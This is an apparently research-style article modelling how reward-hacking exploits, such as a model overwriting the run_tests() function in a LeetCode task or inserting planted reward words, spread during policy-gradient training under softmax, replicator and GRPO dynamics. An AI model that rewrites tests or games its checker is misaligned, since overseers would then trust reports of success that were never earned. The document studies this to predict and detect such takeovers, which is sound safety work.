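# How an exploit takes over in policy-gradient training: bandit and population-genetics models

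## The training loop, the bandit and the population

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it produce answers, scoring them with an automatic checker, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, so a model can sometimes score highly without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the known cases by what the model takes advantage of. They range from using surface features that some scorers favour, such as length, to altering the environment that produces the score, for instance by rewriting the tests that check the model's code. In what follows, an *exploit* is any behaviour that earns high reward without doing the intended task, and *honest behaviour* is an attempt at the task, whether it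 succeeds or fails.

An exploit can appear in hardly any answers before training and in most of them a hundred or two hundred updates later. Two kinds of simple mathematical model describe this change. Bandit models treat the possible behaviours as arms of a bandit, the standard problem of choosing repeatedly among options with different payoffs, and population-genetics models treat them as variants in an evolving population. Both are meant to predict how long the exploit stays rare and how fast it then spreads.

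### One training step

In one training task, the model solves a programming exercise from the website LeetCode. The prompt describes the problem and mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. Because of a flaw in the setup, if the model's answer contains its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one. *Steering RL Training* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, set up this task, and Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, used a version of it for 305 training runs. In their version, an answer receives a reward of 0.5 if the code compiles and another 3 if it passes either the real tests or the ones the model wrote. Solving the problem and overwriting the tests therefore both receive 3.5.

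At each step, the training software picks some prompts and has the model answer each one G times. Each answer is a *rollout*, the G rollouts for a prompt form a *group*, and all the rollouts in the step form a *batch* of size N. Deng and colleagues used 16 prompts and G = 16 by default, so N = 256. The checker gives each rollout a reward, and the software subtracts a baseline from it to get the rollout's *advantage*. The software then changes the model's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. The learning rate η sets the size of the change. The model is a *policy*, a probability distribution over answers. The update is called a policy-gradient step because on average it follows the gradient of the policy's expected reward.

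Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains one that overwrites the tests, three that solve the problem and twelve that compile but fail. The rewards add up to 4 × 3.5 + 12 × 0.5 = 20, so the mean is 1.25. With the mean as baseline, the four high scorers each have an advantage of +2.25 and the twelve failures −0.75. The update reinforces the exploit as strongly as each correct solution because they earn the same reward. The exploit is ahead only when advantages are averaged by behaviour. It has +2.25, while the fifteen honest attempts average −0.15 because most of them failed.

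*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), whose central idea is to use the group's own mean as the baseline. The older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the baseline, and GRPO doesn't need this network. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, that standard deviation is 1.30, so advantages of +2.25 and −0.75 become +1.73 and −0.58. The method also includes a clipping rule, which discourages large changes from any single batch, and a KL penalty. The penalty is β times the policy's divergence from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

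The division looks like housekeeping, but it matters for rare behaviours. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the update from one group exactly for rewards that take two values. If k of the G rollouts succeed, the update is

σ × (average direction of the successes − average direction of the failures), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

The "direction" of a rollout is the parameter change that would most increase its probability, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, σ = 0 and the group doesn't change the parameters. So on a problem the model cannot solve, a group with no exploits has no effect. If the group contains exactly one exploit, the update favors it over all the other rollouts in the group.

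Without the division by σ, the factor is σ² instead of σ. For a lone success among 16 rollouts, σ is 0.24, against 0.5 for an even split. If the contrast in direction is the same, the lone success produces an update 48% as large as the even split when GRPO divides, and only 23% as large when it does not. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises the division because it weights prompts differently according to their difficulty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that removing it puts less weight on prompts where a few answers are right and the rest wrong, which may be a valuable signal. The first exploit on a hard problem appears in this kind of group, so the division helps the model learn from a rare exploit as well as from a rare correct answer.

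### Exploit share, onset time and takeover width

The *exploit share* q is the probability that the current policy produces the exploit, and q0 is its value before training. In a real run, we observe only the fraction of exploits in a batch, which is a noisy estimate of q when q is small. This fraction is taken over all rollouts, whereas *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for reward hacking, divides confirmed cheats by the number of answers that pass the visible tests, on the reasoning that failing answers provide no information about hacking. If 2% of rollouts cheat, 2% solve the problem and 96% fail, q is 0.02 but the *Countdown-Code* measure is 50%. The same run can therefore look far more advanced when plotted with that measure than when plotted with q.

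For the mathematics a different scale is more convenient, the *log-odds*

z = ln(q / (1 − q)).

A share of q = 50% gives z = 0. Shares of 10% and 90% give −2.2 and +2.2, and a share of 0.09% gives −7.0. When q is near zero, a change too small to see on a plot of q can be a large change in z.

The *onset time* t50 is the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are exploits, the definition Deng and colleagues use. They found that repeated runs with identical settings reach that point at different steps, so t50 has a distribution. The *takeover width* is the number of steps q takes to rise from 10% to 90%. An onset is abrupt if the takeover width is small compared with t50.

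Delay and abruptness are separate because they depend on different parts of the rise in z. For the share to reach one half, z has to rise by 7.0 from q0 = 0.09%, but by only 4.6 from q0 = 1%. During the takeover, from 10% to 90%, z has to rise by 4.4 whatever the starting share was. A lower starting share therefore adds to the rise needed before the takeover, but not to the rise during it. The time each part takes also depends on how fast z rises, which can vary within a run. Two runs can both have a t50 of 90 while the takeover lasts 10 steps in one and 60 in the other.

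*Steering RL Training* documents a long delay with the overwritable tests. The model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters. Before training, 0.09% of its answers hacked the tests or tried to. Every run with the loophole open and no countermeasure switched to hacking after roughly 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the trained models exploited the loophole on about 79% of evaluation problems, and on another 14% they gave a correct answer but overwrote the tests anyway. The same training with the loophole closed left the hacking rate at about zero, so the increase was due to the open loophole.

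It is harder to tell whether this onset was also abrupt, because the post plots the rise but doesn't quantify its width. The post's criterion for a hacked run is also looser than t50. Hacking rollouts must outnumber correct ones within a step, which can happen well before hacking reaches one half on hard problems, where few answers are correct.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives a better measurement of the rise. The company trained a one-billion-parameter model on short writing tasks and secretly added reward whenever the text contained a chosen word. When the word was "silver", the share of texts containing it stayed near zero and then climbed to about one half in roughly 20 steps. It took between 38 and 77 steps in total to reach one half, depending on how hard the visible task was. The rise is fairly sharp, but the measurement covers only the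 lower part of the takeover. A planted word is also a mild exploit, since the model can include it and still do the task.

In a second set of runs, Prime Intellect varied the word in stories about an ancient forest. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and reached half after 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was at 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. The company says the rare words took off in the same way as the common ones, only later, as one would expect if rarity affects the delay more than the shape of the curve. The starting rates are uncertain, however. They are all multiples of 1/640, which suggests a sample of 640 stories. If so, the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single story.

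Some takeovers start from a behaviour that is already common, if failed attempts are counted. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small language models write access to the tests, and both rewrote them frequently from the first step. The rewriting mostly failed because the models' own code could not pass the new tests. Over about ten steps the models turned back to honest attempts, and from about step 25 they returned to rewriting, now with print statements that check nothing. The pattern held in five repeated runs for each model. If any rewriting counts as the exploit, its share falls and then rises, which cannot happen in a mathematical model of two behaviours with fixed payoffs. The mathematical models below therefore need a definition that counts only the rewriting that works, which makes the curve a delayed takeover.

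### A bandit with a rare arm

The bandit model leaves out nearly everything about the language model. Each rollout is one pull of an arm, and the policy pulls the exploit arm with probability q and the honest arm with probability 1 − q. Every way of overwriting a test counts as the exploit arm, and every honest program, good or bad, counts as the honest arm. The policy chooses by *softmax*: each arm has a number, its logit, and the arm's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials over all arms. With two arms, the log-odds z is the exploit's logit minus the honest arm's, which is why log-odds are the natural scale here.

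The *reward gap* Δ is the exploit's expected reward minus that of the behaviour it competes with. In the coding task, suppose that the exploit always works, all code compiles and an honest attempt succeeds with probability p. The expected reward is then 3.5 for the exploit and 0.5 + 3p for the honest arm, so Δ = 3(1 − p). A correct solution also receives 3.5, so the exploit has an advantage only because honest attempts sometimes fail, and the gap would be zero for a model that always solved the problem.

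*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) derives how Δ enters the advantages for a model faced with a statement that has no valid proof. The model can bluff by answering that the statement is derivable, which pays a fixed amount for certain, or attempt a refutation, which pays only if it succeeds. In the present notation, if m of the G rollouts in a group are exploits and the baseline is the group mean, the expected advantages are

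exploit: (1 − m/G) Δ  honest attempt: −(m/G) Δ.

With m = 1, G = 16 and p = 0.2, Δ is 2.4 and the formulas give +2.25 and −0.15, matching the worked group above. In any group that contains both behaviours, the sign of Δ determines the average direction of the update, and the mix of behaviours affects only its size.

The two-armed bandit is a strong simplification because it keeps p fixed, while a real model also gets better at the task. Deng and colleagues keep more detail in their simulator by tracking the probabilities of correct, hacking and other answers separately for each prompt.

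### The same process as a population

Population genetics studies how the frequencies of gene variants change under selection, mutation and chance. A variant that leaves more offspring than average becomes more common, much as an arm that gives more reward than average becomes more likely to be chosen. The terms correspond as follows.

| Policy-gradient training | Population genetics |
|---|---|
| One update | One generation |
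| Exploit share q | Frequency of a variant |
| Reward gap Δ, scaled by the learning rate η | Selection coefficient, the variant's proportional advantage in offspring per generation |
| Chance differences between batches of N rollouts | Drift, the change in frequencies that comes from finite population size |
| Exploration: sampling behaviours the policy seldom produces | Mutation |
| Takeover by the exploit | Selective sweep, a beneficial variant's rise from rarity to dominance |

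Policy-gradient training differs from the textbook Wright–Fisher model in how it treats a variant that is missing from a sample. In the Wright–Fisher model, each generation consists of N random draws from the one before, so the frequencies in the sample become the new frequencies. A variant that leaves no offspring is gone until a mutation recreates it. In policy-gradient training, an exploit that is missing from a batch keeps its probability, because that probability is stored in the model's parameters and the batch is only a sample from the model.

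At a share of 0.09%, about four in five batches of 256 rollouts contain no exploit. In a population of 256, one generation without the variant would eliminate it. In the two-arm bandit with the group mean as baseline, a batch without the exploit leaves q unchanged, because every rollout pulled the honest arm and their advantages sum to zero. In a real language model, behaviours share parameters, so training on honest answers can raise or lower the exploit's probability. Even so, bad luck in the early batches delays an exploit rather than eliminating it, so population-genetics results about the *establishment* of rare variants, the point at which chance will probably no longer stop their rise, need adjusting before they apply to training.

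If the selection coefficient in the table is constant, it raises a variant's log-odds at a constant rate, as in the replicator equation of evolutionary theory. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) gives a different rule for ordinary gradient ascent on softmax logits. An arm's logit changes in proportion to the arm's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, so a rare arm's logit changes slowly however high its reward.

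## How fast an exploit grows once it is being sampled

With only two arms, a short calculation gives the exploit's whole trajectory. The result depends on how the training algorithm turns a reward gap into a change in log-odds, which differs between ordinary gradient ascent, natural gradient ascent and GRPO. For an exploit that starts at 0.1%, the takeover width can range from 3% to 64% of the onset time.

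### Ordinary gradient ascent: the softmax law

Let r be the honest arm's expected reward, so that the policy's expected reward is r + qΔ. From the definition of the log-odds, a small change dz in z changes q by q(1 − q) dz, and so changes the expected reward by Δq(1 − q) dz. Ordinary gradient ascent moves z in proportion to this slope. With t counting training steps,

dz/dt = ηΔ q(1 − q).

Multiplying by q(1 − q) again turns the speed of z into the speed of the share:

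dq/dt = ηΔ q²(1 − q)².

When the exploit is rare, the small slope of q with respect to z slows its growth in two ways. A change in z barely affects q, and therefore the expected reward, so gradient ascent moves z slowly. That slow movement of z then has little effect on q. In terms of rollouts, a batch of N contains Nq exploits on average, and each can move z only by a limited amount. At q = 0.1%, z moves 250 times more slowly than at q = 50%.

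Solving the equation means finding a quantity that rises at a constant rate. Here it is 2z + 1/(1 − q) − 1/q, which rises by ηΔ per step and equals zero at q = 50%. The onset time is therefore

t50 = [1/q0 − 1/(1 − q0) + 2 ln((1 − q0)/q0)] / (ηΔ),

or about 1/(ηΔq0) when q0 is small. Halving the starting share roughly doubles the wait.

This derivation treats z as a single adjustable number. In a softmax with a separate logit for each arm, the exploit's logit rises while the honest arm's logit falls by the same amount, so z moves twice as fast, which has the same effect as doubling η. The equation describes the average update when steps are small, and it becomes unreliable when most groups contain no exploit.

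### Natural gradient: the replicator law

A natural gradient removes one of the two slopes. It divides the ordinary gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to a change in the parameter. For two arms and the parameter z, the Fisher information is q(1 − q). The division leaves

dz/dt = ηΔ and dq/dt = ηΔ q(1 − q).

The second equation is the replicator equation for two variants. The log-odds now rise in a straight line whatever the share, and the share follows the S-shaped logistic curve

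q(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − q0)/q0) e^(−ηΔt)), with t50 = ln((1 − q0)/q0) / (ηΔ).

While the exploit is rare, its share doubles every 0.69/(ηΔ) steps. Halving q0 costs one more doubling time.

*Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) linked reinforcement learning to this equation by studying a learner that updates its choice probabilities directly. When the exploit arm gives reward r_e, its probability rises by ηr_e(1 − q). When the honest arm gives reward r_h, the exploit's probability falls by ηr_h q. Weighting each change by how often its arm is chosen gives the expected change, q · ηr_e(1 − q) − (1 − q) · ηr_h q = ηΔq(1 − q), which is the replicator equation. This result depends on the rule updating probabilities, whereas language model training updates parameters, which determine the probabilities.

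With any number of actions, the policy gradient differs from the replicator equation by a factor of the action's own probability, as in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) showed how this factor slows learning in matching pennies, where the learner earns a point for matching an opponent and loses one otherwise. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, the softmax learner seldom played tails, and it recovered slowly. Its shortfall against the best fixed action grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, or in direct proportion to the number of rounds when the game included a third action that always loses. Hedge, an algorithm that adds rewards straight to the logits, kept its shortfall nearly constant. Both learners saw the payoff of every action in every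 round, so the softmax learner recovered slowly because its gradient was small, not because it failed to sample tails.

Hennes and colleagues propose a one-line change that restores replicator dynamics by skipping the gradient through the softmax. Standard training of language models doesn't include that change. The common claim that policy gradient is replicator dynamics is therefore true for the natural gradient and for learners like the one Börgers and Sarin studied, but not for ordinary gradient ascent on logits.

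Some of the confusion comes from the word "fitness". *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as a form of natural selection and writes its dynamics in replicator form, but the "fitness" in its equation already contains the softmax slope, so being rare itself lowers a variant's fitness. In the usual biological model of a sweep, a beneficial mutation has the same advantage at one copy in a thousand as at one in two, so its early growth is exponential.

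### Dividing by the standard deviation: the GRPO law

GRPO makes up for part of the missing speed. Suppose that the exploit always earns 1 and honest attempts always earn 0. The standard deviation of the rewards is then √(q(1 − q)), and dividing the advantages by it gives

dz/dt = η √(q(1 − q)) and dq/dt = η [q(1 − q)]^(3/2).

The speed at which z moves no longer depends on the reward gap, because multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies their standard deviation by the same constant. At q = 0.1%, z now moves 16 times more slowly than at q = 50%, compared with 250 times under the softmax law.

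Rad and colleagues give the exact solution, written for wrong answers dying out under a perfect checker. The same formula with the roles exchanged describes an exploit taking over. The quantity (2q − 1)/√(q(1 − q)) rises by η/2 per step, which gives

t50 = 2(1 − 2q0) / (η√(q0(1 − q0))),

or about 2/(η√q0) for a rare exploit. An exploit has to be four times rarer to take twice as long.

The table shows what the three laws predict for two starting shares. Times are in units of 1/(ηΔ) for the replicator and softmax laws and 1/η for the GRPO law.

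| Law | dq/dt | t50 from 1% | t50 from 0.1% | Takeover width | Width as a share of t50, from 1% | The same, from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | ηΔ q(1 − q) | 4.6 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 96% | 64% |
| GRPO | η [q(1 − q)]^(3/2) | 19.7 | 63 | 10.7 | 54% | 17% |
| Softmax | ηΔ q²(1 − q)² | 108 | 1,013 | 26.6 | 25% | 3% |

Raw times can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the same learning rate means something different in each algorithm. Making the exploit ten times rarer multiplies the wait by 1.5 under the replicator law, 3.2 under the GRPO law and 9.4 under the softmax law. The width stays the same under all three.

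The softmax and GRPO laws thus make the onset later and more abrupt relative to the wait before it. Under these two laws, q is too small to see on a plot for most of the onset time. Starting from 0.1%, reaching 1% takes 89% of the onset time under the softmax law, 69% under the GRPO law, and a third under the replicator law.

Suppose a run starts with 0.09% exploits, as those in *Steering RL Training* did, and reaches 50% at step 90. The takeover width would then be 56 steps under the replicator law, 14 under the GRPO law and 2 under the softmax law. Measuring t50 and the width in the same run therefore provides considerable evidence about which law is closest, even if the effective learning rate is unknown.

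### When honest attempts also earn reward

The GRPO law assumes that only the exploit ever earns reward. On most prompts some honest attempts also succeed, so the standard deviation doesn't shrink to zero with q. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, the standard deviation without any exploits is 0.4, and dividing by it multiplies every advantage by 2.5. This factor stays close to 2.5 while the exploit is rare, so the exploit's early growth follows q², as in the softmax law. With q starting at 0.1%, t50 is about 510/η, compared with 63/η on a prompt where honest attempts always fail.

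Rad and colleagues cover both situations with one equation. They divide answers into good and bad and describe the checker by two acceptance rates, one for good answers (the true-positive rate, TPR) and one for bad answers (the false-positive rate, FPR). The share p of bad answers follows

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]², with J = TPR − FPR,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards at the current p. Since σ is always positive, the sign of J decides the direction. If the checker accepts good answers more often than bad ones, bad answers die out. If it accepts bad answers more often, they take over, and at J = 0 nothing moves on average. To apply this to the two-armed bandit, read "bad" as the exploit and "good" as an honest attempt, whether or not it succeeds. With rewards of 0 and 1, J is then −Δ, and the change of sign is the familiar condition that the exploit must pay more than what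 it competes with.

Their equation also has a version for behaviours that come in several kinds. If honest answers fall into K equally common approaches and exploits into M, the speed is proportional to 1/K + 1/M. This sum is 2 for one exploit against one honest approach and 1.1 for one exploit against ten, so onset would be 1.8 times as late with ten if they stayed equally common. The softmax slope is again the reason. Each of the ten honest approaches has a small probability, so its logit moves slowly, and the exploit's probability must rise almost entirely through its own logit.

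To test the change of sign, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the checker's verdicts at random, at different rates for correct and incorrect programs. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | Incorrect programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
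|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of the effect matches the prediction in every row. The two rows with J = 0.3 also illustrate the role of σ. When the checker rejects most correct programs but accepts no incorrect ones, rewards are rare and σ is small, so GRPO's division by σ enlarges the updates. At the starting accuracy and for large groups, the equation predicts that learning is more than twice as fast in this setting as in the other, where the checker rejects no correct programs. The gains, 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points respectively, agree with that order. The paper attributes the difference to the speed of convergence late in training, but its own formulas imply that training should converge faster in that phase when the checker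 rejects no correct programs, which is the opposite of the order in these data.

At J = −0.1, accuracy collapsed much faster than the equation predicts. It fell by 4.5 in log-odds, while perfect checking raised it by only 0.6. The misleading checker should have moved the log-odds in the opposite direction at about a fifteenth of the speed of perfect checking at the start, and more slowly still as correct answers disappeared. Rad and colleagues suggest that more answers may run over the length limit as the model deteriorates and receive zero even if they would have been right, which would contribute to the collapse. It is also easier to lose the ability to solve unseen problems than to gain it. The experiment supports the sign of the growth rate but gives little support for its size. It also doesn't directly test the onset of a rare exploit, since incorrect programs were the majority from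 the beginning and the random flips rewarded no particular way of being wrong.

### A different set of closed forms

A reader who looks up the growth law for GRPO may find a quite different formula. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive the success rate on a single prompt as a sine curve:

q(t) = sin²(t/(2β) + arcsin √q0), until q reaches 1.

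Here β is the weight of a KL penalty that keeps each update close to the policy of the *previous step*, whereas the usual KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. A larger β makes each update smaller, so 1/β acts as the learning rate.

The formula differs because Heckel and colleagues assume infinitely many rollouts per prompt and let each update choose the best new probability distribution directly, without going through logits. In small steps, this amounts to a natural gradient. For RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts and does not divide by the standard deviation, they obtain exactly the logistic curve of the replicator law. GRPO's division by √(q(1 − q)) then makes z move faster when the exploit is rare, because there is no softmax slope for the division to offset.

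Under these assumptions, rarity hardly delays an exploit's growth. The time to reach one half is 1.37β from a start of 1% and 1.51β from 0.1%, and it never exceeds 1.57β however rare the behaviour is. This can't be realistic for an exploit that most batches don't contain. Heckel and colleagues therefore introduce a second clock, which weights each moment of training in proportion to 1/q, the typical number of rollouts needed to see one success. On this clock, GRPO takes 17.9β from 1% and 61.2β from 0.1%, while RLOO takes 103β and 1,005β from the same starts. These times are close to the 19.7 and 63 for the GRPO law and the 108 and 1,013 for the softmax law, because counting rollouts restores the factor q that the natural gradient removed.

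Their general formula also covers weightings that deliberately strengthen rare successes. One that they propose, Linear-R, divides the advantage by the success rate. In the ordinary softmax gradient, this cancels one factor of q and makes the early growth exponential. Linear-R is meant to help models learn problems that they seldom solve, and it raised final accuracy on arithmetic puzzles from about 74% to 80%. On a prompt where only the exploit earns reward, though, it would probably shorten the exploit's delay.

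Those arithmetic puzzles also allow a rough comparison of GRPO and RLOO. Qwen2.5-3B began with 2.5% correct answers. If every puzzle had started at that rate, with RLOO following the softmax law and GRPO the GRPO law, RLOO should have needed about 1.9 times as many steps as GRPO to reach one half, even with the doubled learning rate that Heckel and colleagues gave it. But they report that all the methods performed similarly for the first 150 to 200 steps. This doesn't refute the two laws for a single prompt, because the average combines puzzles of very different difficulty and learning on one puzzle helps with others. It suggests that differences between the laws can disappear in a curve averaged over a whole task.

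### The planted words

The best public data for testing how onset depends on the starting share come from Prime Intellect's experiments with planted words. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B for up to 100 steps, with 128 rollouts per step and a learning rate of 1e-4. For the forest stories, it removed all the formatting rules used in its other prompts and did a separate training run for each word. The size of the hidden reward and the learning rate are unknown in the units of the laws, but both should be the same for every word, so dividing each onset time by the one for "midnight" cancels them.

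| Word | Share before training | Steps to half | Relative to "midnight" | Replicator law | GRPO law | Softmax law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | over 5.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

No law matches the whole column. The two common words agree almost perfectly with the replicator law. The three rare ones took much longer than that law predicts, and fall nearer the GRPO law or between the GRPO and softmax laws. Prime Intellect describes the relation between log frequency and delay as linear above about 1% and flatter below. But only two runs above 1% had a measurable delay, which is too few to test whether the relation is linear ("whisper", the sixth word, already appeared in 84%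 of stories). Below 1% the relation looks steeper, apart from the near tie between "copper" and "ocean". Each doubling of frequency shortened the delay by about 3 steps between "midnight" and "forgotten", about 15 between "ocean" and "midnight", and more than 55 between "Tuesday" and "copper".

The starting shares are the weakest part of this evidence. If the sample was 640 stories, a figure that is inferred rather than published, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One appearance in 640 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.004% to 0.87% for the true share, and three appearances give 0.1% to 1.4%. The three rare words could therefore have had the same true share, or their true order could have been the reverse.

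Errors of this size could reconcile the GRPO law with the observed delays. If the true share of "midnight" was 2.5%, the law and the delays together imply shares of about 6% for "forgotten", 0.4% for "copper" and "ocean", and a little under 0.1% for "Tuesday". All five published counts lie within two standard errors of those values. The softmax law needs larger errors, mainly because it predicts that "forgotten" would take over much sooner than it did.

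The replicator law has the opposite problem. When its speed is set from the two common words, it predicts that "copper" should have reached one half by step 24, but "copper" got there at step 45. To take that long, it would have had to start near 0.002%, and the chance of finding even two "copper" stories among 640 would then be about one in 10,000. These odds are rough because the speed is estimated from two runs, but sampling error alone probably doesn't explain why the rare words were so slow.

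The words may also differ in more than frequency. Training for "Tuesday" changed the rest of the story too. The share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Prime Intellect interprets this as a shift from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a weekday fits better. Training for "copper" changed almost nothing else, since a copper key or copper-coloured leaves can appear in any forest. A bandit model treats both words as arms that differ only in their starting share. If the model had to learn a different kind of story before it could easily use "Tuesday", that caused some of the delay. The company reports no repeat runs for the individual words either, although Deng and colleagues found that onset times vary between identical runs.

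Which law should have applied depends on whether the training software divided the advantages by their standard deviation, a detail missing from the write-up of the experiment. According to *bring your own algorithms*, a documentation page for Prime Intellect's training library, the default is the reward minus the group's baseline, without the division. The library's later documentation gives the same default. The experiment's learning rate equals the default listed for Prime Intellect's hosted training service, so the other defaults plausibly applied too, though this isn't certain. If they did, plain gradient ascent would be expected to follow the softmax law, but the observed delays depend less on rarity than that law predicts.

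The optimizer could account for the difference, but neither the write-up nor *bring your own algorithms* names one. Language-model training commonly uses Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. A small but steady gradient then produces nearly as large a step as a big one, which would offset part of the slowness at low q and bring growth closer to the replicator law. The offset would be weaker for a very rare word because its gradient is intermittent. At 0.16%, about four batches in five contain no hit. This would fit the data, in which common words grow at close to the replicator rate and rare ones grow more slowly. Nobody has tested this explanation on these runs. Repeating them with plain gradient ascent, and measuring shares on tens of thousands of stories, would separate the optimizer's effect from that of the growth law.

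A more direct test would be to plot z against training steps for a single run. The plot is a straight line under the replicator law but curves upwards under the GRPO and softmax laws, because the exploit's relative growth rate rises as it becomes less rare. Prime Intellect calls the rise an "exponential takeoff", which taken strictly would mean a straight line, but it publishes no fit that would distinguish exponential growth from faster growth.

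Prime Intellect also measured the variance of the hidden reward within groups in the runs that rewarded "silver". The variance stayed near zero at first, climbed steeply during the takeover and then fell. In every run where the word took over, the variance peaked within two steps of the takeoff, when between 34% and 58% of texts contained the word. For a reward that is either present or absent, the variance is q(1 − q) times a constant, which is highest at q = 50% and already at 90% of that maximum at q = 34%. The same peak will therefore appear under any of the three laws whenever q passes through 50%, whether it rises quickly or slowly. This means the variance is not separate evidence about how the exploit grew, although Prime Intellect presents it as the mechanism behind its other findings.

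## Competition between the exploit and honest solutions

The two-armed bandit keeps the honest arm's reward fixed, but in a real run honest attempts often improve before the exploit is common enough to notice. The simplest model that allows for this has three arms. Failure earns 0, honest work earns 0.8 on average because it succeeds on 80% of tasks, and the exploit always earns 1. These rewards come from simulations in a July 2026 LessWrong post by Geodesic, an AI alignment research group.

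If the baseline is the policy's current average reward R̄, the exploit's advantage is 1 − R̄. While the model mostly fails, R̄ is near 0 and the exploit's advantage is almost 1. As honest solutions become more common, R̄ rises towards 0.8 and the exploit's advantage falls towards 0.2. Once honest solutions stop improving, their advantage is close to zero, and the exploit's 0.2 is the only substantial advantage.

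### A worked example under replicator dynamics

Suppose training starts with 89.9% failure, 10% honest work and 0.1% exploits. Under the replicator law, the logarithm of the ratio of two arms' probabilities changes at a constant rate, η times the difference in their rewards. With time in units of 1/η, honest work overtakes failure after ln(8.99)/0.8 ≈ 2.7 units. The exploit starts 100 times rarer than honest work, and the logarithm of their ratio changes by only 0.2 per unit, so the exploit needs ln(100)/0.2 ≈ 23 units to overtake honest work.

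| Time (1/η) | Failure | Honest work | Exploit | Exploit's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.92 |
| 2.7 | 49.6% | 49.6% | 0.9% | 0.59 |
| 8.2 | 1.2% | 94.0% | 4.8% | 0.20 |
| 12.0 | under 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 23.0 | near 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.10 |
| 34.0 | near 0 | 10% | 90% | 0.02 |

Honest work peaks at 94% after 8.2 units, when the average reward reaches 0.8. After that, its advantage is negative and it declines, even though its reward has not changed.

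Without any honest reward, the exploit would reach one half after 6.9 units, with a takeover width of 4.4. Competition from honest solutions raises the time to 23 units and the width to 22. The exploit takes over later and more gradually because its reward advantage over honest solutions is much smaller than its advantage over failure.

Early in this run, training appears to be going well. Honest work and average reward rise together, and the exploit stays below 5% until honest work has peaked. The exploit takes 3 units to grow from 0.1% to 1%, then another 9 to reach 10%. Because of this slowdown, a straight line through the exploit's log-odds at 0.1% and 1% predicts a takeover at 9 units, but the takeover actually happens at 23.

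If the software divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, the exploit's advantage depends on the spread of honest rewards as well as their average. Take a group of 16 with one exploit and 15 honest attempts that average 0.8. If 12 of the honest attempts earn 1 and three earn 0, the exploit's scaled advantage is +0.48, the same as that of each honest success. If all 15 earn exactly 0.8, it is +3.87, the same as for a lone exploit among 15 failures. A graded reward on which honest attempts have levelled off can therefore make the exploit's advantage as large as it was early in training, when honest attempts failed.

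### Why the exploit can shrink under ordinary gradient ascent

The best arm's share never falls under the replicator law, but it can fall under ordinary gradient ascent on softmax logits, because each logit changes at a rate of η times the arm's share times its advantage. Honest work starts with a hundred times the exploit's share and a slightly smaller advantage, so its logit initially rises about 80 times faster.

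While the exploit is very rare, its logit hardly moves, so its share depends only on the logits of honest work and failure, which set the softmax denominator. Honest work's logit rises by as much as failure's falls, so the exploit's share is proportional to √(h(1 − h)), where h is the share of honest work. The exploit's share therefore grows until h reaches one half and shrinks after that.

In the worked example, the exploit rises from 0.10% to 0.17% in the 8.3 units it takes honest work to reach 50%. It falls back to 0.10% when honest work reaches 90%, and to 0.03% when honest work reaches 99%, after 76 units. With 256 rollouts per batch, the exploit appears once every four batches at the start, once every two or three at the peak, and once every twelve at the end. An observer would reasonably conclude that training was removing the exploit. Dividing by the standard deviation changes only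 how fast the policy moves along this path.

The exploit still takes over eventually. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) proved that under exact gradients every arm with less than the highest reward dies out. The proof replaces each logit θ with v = e^(−θ). The difference in v between two arms then changes at a rate of η times their reward gap, divided by Z, the sum of e^θ over all arms.

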